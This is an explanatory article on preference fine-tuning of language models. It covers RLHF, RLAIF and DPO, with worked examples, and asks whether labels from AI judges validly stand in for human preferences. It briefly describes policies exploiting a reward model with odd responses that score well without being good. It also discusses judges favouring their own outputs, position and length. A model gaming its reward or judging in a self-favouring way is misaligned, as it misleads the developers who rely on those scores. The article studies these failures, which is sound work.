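# Are preference labels written by language models valid for fine-tuning other language models?

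## Background: fine-tuning a language model on preferences

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. At that point it continues a question much as a web page might, often with more questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers then train the model on example answers, on preferences, and, through reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check.

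In the preference stage, a preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged to be better. In the original method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labeller is a person. When a second language model, the judge, supplies the labels or scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here, an action is a whole response.

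Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Also, many qualities of a good answer, such as tone or tact, have no single correct example to imitate.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from many language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The response from Flan-T5-XXL was just "Jacob Zuma". The response from GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advised checking recent sources, since political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's response.

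The label records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and the person may have preferred it for any of those qualities.

The standard three-step method for using such labels comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

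1. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The result is the starting point for everything later. It also serves as the reference policy, from which the final policy must not stray too far.
2. The model produces several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and people say which they prefer. The developers then train a reward model on these labels. This is usually a copy of the language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Training pushes the number up for preferred responses and down for rejected ones.
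3. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy.

After this training, a policy that initially favoured "Jacob Zuma" should favour the Ramaphosa answer and also answer other questions somewhat more in that style.

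People don't label any responses in the third step. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step and relied on a reward model they had trained on human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 other prompts. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons, but between rounds human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

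To turn choices into numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. Then the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

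When the labellers are people, the left-hand side is the human preference probability, the chance that a person from the intended population prefers A to B for that prompt. The hidden $r$ is the human objective, the standard of quality that the choices supposedly reveal.

If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1 and the Zuma answer has a reward of 0, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, about 73 percent of people should prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Equal rewards would give an even split, while a difference of 2 would raise the share to about 88 percent and a difference of 3 to about 95 percent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

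Fitting the reward model means running the formula backwards. For each label the developers compute the probability that the current reward model gives to the choice the person actually made, and they adjust the model to reduce the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

When the two responses' rewards differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the reward model and 1.31 if it disagrees. Over many labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it will fit any labeller's choices.

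Under this assumption, only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any probability. The assumption also requires preferences to follow a consistent order. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. No choice of rewards can represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

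Under the formula, disagreement also implies that two responses are close in quality, when it may come from careless labellers or from people who want different things. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95 percent however large the difference in reward.

People often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair of responses had been equally hard to judge, that rate would correspond to a preference probability of about 0.84, or a reward difference of about 1.6.

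### The training objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious thing to do is to make the expected reward as large as possible. This goes wrong because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text in its training data, and a policy under strong pressure finds odd responses that score well without being good. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

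$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken in the first term over prompts and the policy's responses to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The positive number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for diverging from the reference policy.

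Suppose the two answers about South Africa were the only ones possible, with rewards of 1 for Ramaphosa and 0 for Zuma. Let the reference policy give the Ramaphosa answer 40 percent of the time, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. A policy identical to the reference has an expected reward of 0.40 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.46, for a net of 0.54. The best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 83 percent of the time, for a net of 0.63.

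That 83 percent comes from an exact formula. For any reward function, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero, that is, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

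In words, training takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\exp(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$ is simply the odds that a labeller prefers A to B. Writing $p$ for that preference probability gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

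So the labellers' odds enter the final policy raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the Ramaphosa answer rises from 40 percent to 64 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to more than 99.9 percent, even though 27 people in 100 preferred the other answer. A low $\beta$ turns a moderate majority among labellers into near certainty in the policy, whether or not the majority was right.

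### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula makes it possible to drop the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the expression for $\pi^*$, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the loss for the reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

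$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) requires the labels, the reference policy and an ordinary training loop, with no sampling of new responses during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

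DPO still involves a reward, which is implicit in how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this implicit reward can express any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset. Lambert notes that it often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one by more, with poorly understood effects on other responses. He also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in direct comparisons, though DPO remains popular for its simplicity. Neither method can correct for flawed labels, because both fit the same preference probabilities.

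### How the labels moved from people to models

The modern method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. They also tested a program in place of the contractors, which looked up the true reward in the game or simulator and always picked the clip with more of it. The program could not be mistaken because the task came with a known reward, but nobody can write such a program to judge the quality of an essay or the tact of advice.

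Other researchers applied the method to language, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues then extended it to general instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters fine-tuned this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

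The paper describes the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. There was some evidence that other people shared these preferences. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other labellers. However, the other labellers had been hired and screened in the same way.

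Language models began to replace human labellers in the same year. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but took all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness from a language model, which chose between two responses according to a written principle. From that point on, the pipeline was the same as in RLHF, with one reward model trained on both sets of labels. The paper introduced the term RLAIF. As the paper notes, RLHF had already gone part of the way, since the reward during training comes from a model and not directly from a person. But in RLHF that model has learned from human choices about responses of the same kind, and *Constitutional AI* removed those choices for harmlessness.

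In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose model as the judge for every label. They took existing datasets of human comparisons on summaries and dialogue, trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the judge's labels for the same data, and compared the resulting policies. Human evaluators found the two kinds of policy about equally good on summaries and helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge score each response directly during training, without a reward model. They observe that training a reward model on a judge's labels is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another.

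Cost drove much of the shift to preference labels written by models. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Lambert, writing in 2026, puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at less than a cent. He reports that most of the popular open datasets for DPO-style training now use model labels. Leading companies still pay for human data and regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. He offers no measurement to support this. The distinction matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

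### What changes when a judge supplies the labels

Let $p_H$ be the probability that a human prefers A to B, and $p_J$ the probability that the judge does, with a given prompt. Every formula above holds with $p_J$ in place of $p_H$ if the judge's choices also fit a Bradley-Terry model. The reward model then recovers the rewards that best fit the judge's choices, and the final policy is the reference policy multiplied by the judge's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

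Suppose the judge had learned only from text written before 2018, when Zuma was still president, and preferred the Ramaphosa answer 27 percent of the time, while people preferred it 73 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training would lower that answer's probability from 40 percent to 8 percent. The loss would still fall and the reward would still rise, as they do with good labels, and nothing measured during training would reveal the mistake.

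It is therefore unclear what such training optimises. The objective may be a hidden human one that the judge's labels accurately reflect, or an imperfect stand-in for it. It may also be best described as the judge's own pattern of choices, whatever that pattern is.

Another question is whether a judge's labels measure human preferences at all. A human label records, with some noise, which of two responses one person preferred. No person makes that choice when a judge writes the label. The judge in Lee and colleagues' main experiments was a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had been through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Any information it had about human preferences came from text that people had written, from examples of instructions and answers, and from the wording of the labelling prompt. Those sources may be enough to predict what people would choose. That depends on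 how closely $p_J$ follows $p_H$, and on the prompts and kinds of response for which they differ.

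## How a language model produces a preference label

Developers compute the judge preference probability $p_J$ from a judge's output, and the result depends on the prompt they write. Lee and colleagues describe one method in enough detail to follow step by step.

### The basic procedure

The prompt has up to four parts, always in the same order.

1. Instructions describe the task. The short version for summaries tells the judge that it is an expert rater and asks which of two summaries is better. The long version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human labellers do.
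2. Worked examples, which are optional, each show a text, two responses and a label.
3. The item to label consists of the text or conversation, then response 1, then response 2.
4. A closing string such as "Preferred Response=" makes "1" or "2" the natural continuation.

The judge does not have to write anything. At the end of the prompt it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The developers read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Some probability goes to other tokens, so they rescale the two with a softmax, which makes them add up to one:

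$$p(\text{1}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1 - \ell_2)$$

This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a single human label usually shows only which response was preferred. The developers then run the prompt again with the two responses swapped and average the results.

Researchers who want written reasoning first replace the closing string with a request to explain which response is better. They then append the judge's explanation to the prompt, put the closing string back, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

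Developers cannot always use a judge's token probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports tests of 21 judges from nine providers, most of which do not expose these probabilities. Developers can instead have the judge write out its choice, but this gives a hard label with no indication of how close the decision was. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of judge. Most judges are general-purpose models. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* that specialised judge models exist but that few published training recipes use them, because frontier models already have extensive training in judging.

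When Lee and colleagues had the judge score single responses directly, they asked it for a rating from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, and rescaled the average to run from −1 to 1 for use as the reward.

### An example in which the two orders disagree

Take the two answers about the South African president again, with invented log-probabilities.

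| Order in the prompt | Log-probability of "1" | Log-probability of "2" | Probability for the Ramaphosa answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa, then Zuma | −0.4 | −1.6 | 77% |
| Zuma, then Ramaphosa | −0.6 | −1.0 | 40% |
| Average | | | 58% |

Both times the judge favours the answer that comes first. The average still leans towards the Ramaphosa answer, because the judge favours the first answer more strongly when it is the Ramaphosa one.

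With a soft label $p$, the loss for the reward model becomes $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the difference in reward between the two responses. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, so a label of 58 percent pulls the difference towards 0.34. A hard label would record only that the Ramaphosa answer won. A stricter rule would treat the pair as a tie, because the winner changed when the responses were shown in the other order.

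Averaging the two runs removes the bias towards a slot, but it also weakens the judge's preference between the answers. The numbers above fit a judge whose log-odds favour the Ramaphosa answer by 0.4 and the first slot by 0.8. Without the slot bias, that judge would give the Ramaphosa answer 60 percent, so the average of 58 is nearly right. If the log-odds favoured the first slot by 3 instead, the two runs would give the Ramaphosa answer 97 percent and 7 percent, and the average would be 52, which loses most of the judge's preference for that answer.

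### How instructions and format change the label

Lee and colleagues compared several prompts by how often the resulting label matched a human's choice. On summaries, the short instructions gave 76.1 percent agreement, and the long instructions with written reasoning gave 78.0 percent. Adding eight worked examples to the long instructions, without written reasoning, lowered agreement to 69.8 percent, but on harmlessness, two examples raised agreement from 69.4 to 72.1 percent. Sampling 16 explanations for each summary pair and averaging the results also lowered agreement, to 72.8 percent at the most random setting. Replacing the largest PaLM 2 model with the smallest lowered agreement to 62.7 percent. The summary figures cover only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, so they probably overstate how often the model agrees with humans.

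Changing only the prompt, while keeping the responses the same, changed many of the labels. A judge can also write out its reasoning and still produce an unsound label. In one of the paper's examples, the judge rejected a summary for claiming that a girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

Asking which response is more harmful, rather than which is less harmful, may change which one the model prefers. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues asked which response was the most harmful, while Bai and colleagues asked which was less harmful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on mathematical comparisons in which words such as "more" and "less" biased models' answers towards the word in the question, even though the questions were logically equivalent.

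### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, the judge's prompt contains a conversation, a principle, and two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues normalise the probabilities of (A) and (B) and use them as a soft label. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A reward model trained on these labels learns something like an average over the principles, and they found this more robust than using a single principle throughout.

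Developers can change the labels by rewriting the principles. When the trained model became too harsh and accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage such responses, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

Without written reasoning, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. With reasoning, the judge's explanation usually named a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 100 percent. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. A label of 99 percent corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, and a label of 60 percent to only 0.4. The adjusted label still showed which response the judge had chosen, but the developers had largely set its strength.

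### Several criteria

A judge can also rate responses on separate criteria, and developers can derive the preference from the ratings. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a widely used dataset this way in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the four responses together, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4's instructions explained what each score meant and required a reason for each rating. The four scores for each response are averaged, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

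Averaging the ratings treats the four criteria as equally important, and this choice can determine the preference label. Suppose one response scores 5 on both instruction-following and helpfulness but 2 and 3 on the other two criteria, while another scores 4 on all four. The second wins by 4 to 3.75. If instruction-following and helpfulness counted double, the first would win by 4.17 to 4 with the same ratings.

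Cui and colleagues compared the separate ratings with a single overall score from GPT-4. Reward models trained with the separate ratings predicted human choices more accurately on one dataset (65.2 percent versus 62.0 percent) and about equally well on three others. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the criteria, because GPT-4 was shown all four responses at once for the separate ratings but only one at a time for the overall score.

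### A rubric for each prompt

Rubrics go further, with a different list of criteria for every prompt. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics from physicians. The judge decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, of which there are about 11 per prompt. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the score is

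$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and 2 for plain language, and subtract 4 for recommending a drug without knowing the patient's history. A response that meets the first two criteria but incurs the penalty scores 4 out of 10, so a response that only advises emergency care is preferred, with 5 out of 10. If the penalty were 2 points, the first response would score 6 and be preferred instead. Ye and colleagues used such scores directly as rewards, but comparing the scores of two responses gives a preference label.

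A rubric breaks one vague question into many narrow ones, but the answers still depend on the judge. Ye and colleagues had three judge models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. GPT-4.1 gave them a score of 0.147, Kimi-K2-Instruct 0.250, and Qwen3-32B itself 0.288. They conclude that weaker judges make more errors and so give higher scores. The results fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1, which gave the lowest score, agreed best with physicians about which criteria were met. But Qwen3-32B, which gave the highest score, was grading its own answers, so bias towards them may have contributed.

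### Position

Some of a judge's errors are systematic biases, which shift its verdicts in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present. Bias toward a position in the prompt is the easiest to detect, because swapping two responses cannot change which is better. If the judge picks the same position in both orders, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56 percent. In these cases, the largest nearly always picked the first position and the smallest nearly always picked the second.

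Recent judges vary at least as much. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested several on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human judgements. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.004 and GPT-5.4 by 0.083. Qwen 3 8B was off by 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69 percent of the time. It was also the most consistent judge when given the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt does not reveal this bias. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have affected these results.

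This measure can be small even when there are many reversals, because reversals that favor the first slot cancel out those that favor the second. The flip rate includes both kinds, since it is the share of pairs whose winner changes with the order. The median flip rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers.

Flip rates can be much higher when the responses are alike. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles at nearly equal length, and four judges compare the summaries in both orders. Between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose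 whichever summary came first in both orders for 52 percent of pairs, and whichever came second for 1 percent. When the article came last, it did so for 7 percent and 26 percent. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can find little difference in quality. Pairs for preference training may often differ this little, since both responses commonly come from the same model.

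Position bias depends on the task and the prompt as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first slot in both orders for one.

Swapping and averaging is the standard remedy. Another is to let the judge declare a tie, but Zarei and colleagues found that when judges compared overall quality, this option alone made verdicts less consistent in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its rate of disagreement between orders rose from 53 to 70 percent because having the option changed its other choices.

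Judging worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary, criterion by criterion, and then compared the summaries with ties allowed. This cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent relative to judging by criterion without written analyses or ties. But most of the verdicts were then ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, so developers who keep only consistent winners may have few labels left.

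### Length

A preference for longer responses is harder to classify as an error, because a longer answer may be more useful and people often prefer it too. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) therefore compares language-model judges with people. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they chose the longer response, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. A measure based on this gap was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for the older GPT-3.5, where zero means equal agreement in both cases.

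Measurements from 2026 differ on how much judges favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that the problem had shrunk greatly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested 15 judges, found a strong preference for length in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries in their study, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer.

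The task probably explains much of the difference. Both Norman and colleagues and Zarei and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, but its verdicts clearly depended on length only in Zarei and colleagues' study. A few extra words in a short summary can hold another fact from the article, so some of the longer summaries in that study may have been better. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so they cannot tell whether the preference for length was a bias or a sound judgement. Norman and colleagues' correlations have a similar limitation, since a judge that ignores length would be wrong wherever people care about length. Developers therefore need to check the judge they plan to use on their own kind of prompt, preferably against some human choices.

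The most direct remedy is to compare responses of equal length. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it came within 10 percent of a target. The summaries in a pair then differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57 percent of the time. Developers can also estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it, but they cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether long responses win because the judge overrates length or because they are better.

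### Preference for the judge's own text

Researchers test for self-preference by having a judge compare its own responses with those of other models and checking whether it favours its own more than people or other judges do. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found this favouritism, and it describes a possible explanation. Judges may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and this usually includes their own.

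There is little evidence on whether recent judges favour their own outputs. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found that overall it favoured its own summaries no more than the other judges did, but this result covers only one model and one task.

Saito and colleagues argue that self-preference matters little for RLAIF, because both responses in a pair come from the same model. They often do, but in *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote responses. If the perplexity explanation is right, the judge could also be biased on pairs from a single model, favouring whichever response is more predictable to it.

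*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses two common precautions against biased judging. GPT-5.1 wrote all the responses and also judged them, so it could not favour its own responses over another model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from a different company, then scored a sample of the same responses and agreed moderately with GPT-5.1's judgements. A second judge helps to reveal favouritism towards one model's style, but not a preference that both judges share.

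### Uneven accuracy across kinds of prompt

A language model may judge some kinds of response well and others poorly. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's labels with human labels on 500 pairs from each of several categories, leaving out ties. GPT-3.5 reasoned in writing and was given each pair in both orders. Its labels matched the human labels 78 percent of the time for open questions, but only 56 percent for mathematics and 48 percent for multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give about 50 percent. GPT-3.5 tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

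Li and colleagues improved the labels by giving the judge the correct answer and having it check each response's final answer first. Correct responses automatically beat wrong ones, and the judge compared the reasoning only when both were correct. If both were wrong, the pair had no effect on training. Accuracy rose to 80 percent for mathematics and 82 percent for multiple choice, while the cost per prompt rose by about a tenth. The method requires an answer key, which most requests for advice or creative writing do not have.

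The best judges of 2026 are much better at recognising correct answers. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched the correct label 96 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so 67 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 66 percent. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, all 21 judges scored between 79 and 85 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked among the top five. A developer who chose Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench result would have had a poor judge for mathematics and code.

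Reliability can also vary within a single task. Even with written analysis and ties allowed, the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study sometimes gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the two summaries was swapped. This typically happened in 43 percent of comparisons of how informative the summaries were, but in only 4 percent of comparisons of how fluent they were.

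## Is the training optimising a black-box human objective?

A common description of RLHF treats human judgement as a black box. People can't write down their standard of quality, but they can say which responses meet it better, and training moves the policy towards the responses that meet it best. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, turn this description into a mathematical problem, which is to find the input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, that minimises an unknown function $f$. The algorithm never sees a value of $f$, only a ranking of the inputs it submits. RLHF inspired the problem, and $f$ represents the human objective with its sign flipped, so that lower is better.

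### Optimising with rankings alone

Researchers call the source of such answers an oracle. A preference oracle picks the better option without revealing how good the options are. An $(m,k)$-ranking oracle takes $m$ inputs and returns the best $k$ of them in order, so a comparison of two responses comes from a $(2,1)$ oracle. One ranking contains $km - (k^2+k)/2$ pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked four to nine responses in full, so they acted as $(4,4)$ to $(9,9)$ oracles.

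A single comparison is enough to estimate which way to move. The algorithm draws two random vectors $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, adds a small multiple $\mu$ of each to the current point, and asks which of the two new points is better. The estimate is

$$\hat g(x) = \operatorname{sign}\big(f(x+\mu\xi_1) - f(x+\mu\xi_2)\big)\,(\xi_1 - \xi_2)$$

and the algorithm takes a small step in the opposite direction, which is towards the better of the two.

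Suppose $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which the algorithm does not know, and the current point is (3, 1), where $f$ is 10. Let the random vectors be (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.6), and let $\mu$ be 0.1. The test points are then (3.05, 0.98) and (2.96, 1.06), with values of 10.26 and 9.89, so the oracle picks the second. The gradient estimate is (0.9, −0.8), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (2.91, 1.08), where $f$ is 9.63. The step moves the second coordinate slightly away from the minimum, but it lowers $f$ overall and needs only one answer from the oracle.

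Tang and colleagues prove that this works on average. The gradient of $f$ points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. Multiplying the average estimate by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives at least the gradient's length minus an error term. The error term is proportional to $\mu$, to a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and to a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. Unless the gradient is zero, the sum is positive when $\mu$ is small enough. The average estimate then points in a direction in which $f$ rises, so a small step against the estimate lowers $f$ on average.

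Their algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, repeats this step many times and averages over all the comparisons in each ranking. "ZO" stands for "zeroth-order", which means that the algorithm uses no derivatives of $f$. After $T$ steps in $d$ dimensions, the smallest gradient along its path has an expected size of order $\sqrt{d/T}$. Halving that size takes four times as many steps, and doubling $d$ doubles the steps needed for the same result. The algorithm is guaranteed only to approach a flat point, which may not be the lowest one.

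An optimiser loses little by using only rankings. In tests on standard functions and simulated robots, ZO-RankSGD did about as well as a similar method that used the values of $f$. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) later derived the same order of queries for a ranking method as for methods that use values, even when the evaluations are noisy. So if the black-box description fails for language models, it is probably not because comparisons carry too little information.

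The method works with people in a small setting. Tang and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with $x$ as the random noise from which the model starts an image. They ranked the variants themselves. After some rounds, hands and eyes looked more accurate, and in one image a missing glass of orange juice appeared. There is also a practical limit on $\mu$, since people cannot rank images that look identical.

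### How ordinary RLHF differs

The mathematical problem assumes that a stable $f$ exists, that the oracle's answers come from $f$, and that the optimiser chooses each query based on its current point. Ordinary RLHF departs from all three assumptions to some degree.

The plainest difference is the choice of queries. ZO-RankSGD queries points around its current position, so the queries change as it moves. In the standard pipeline, people compare responses from an early version of the policy, and then the labelling stops. PPO then queries the reward model, which returns a score and not just an order, while DPO on a fixed dataset makes no new queries. However, developers can collect fresh comparisons between rounds, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer.

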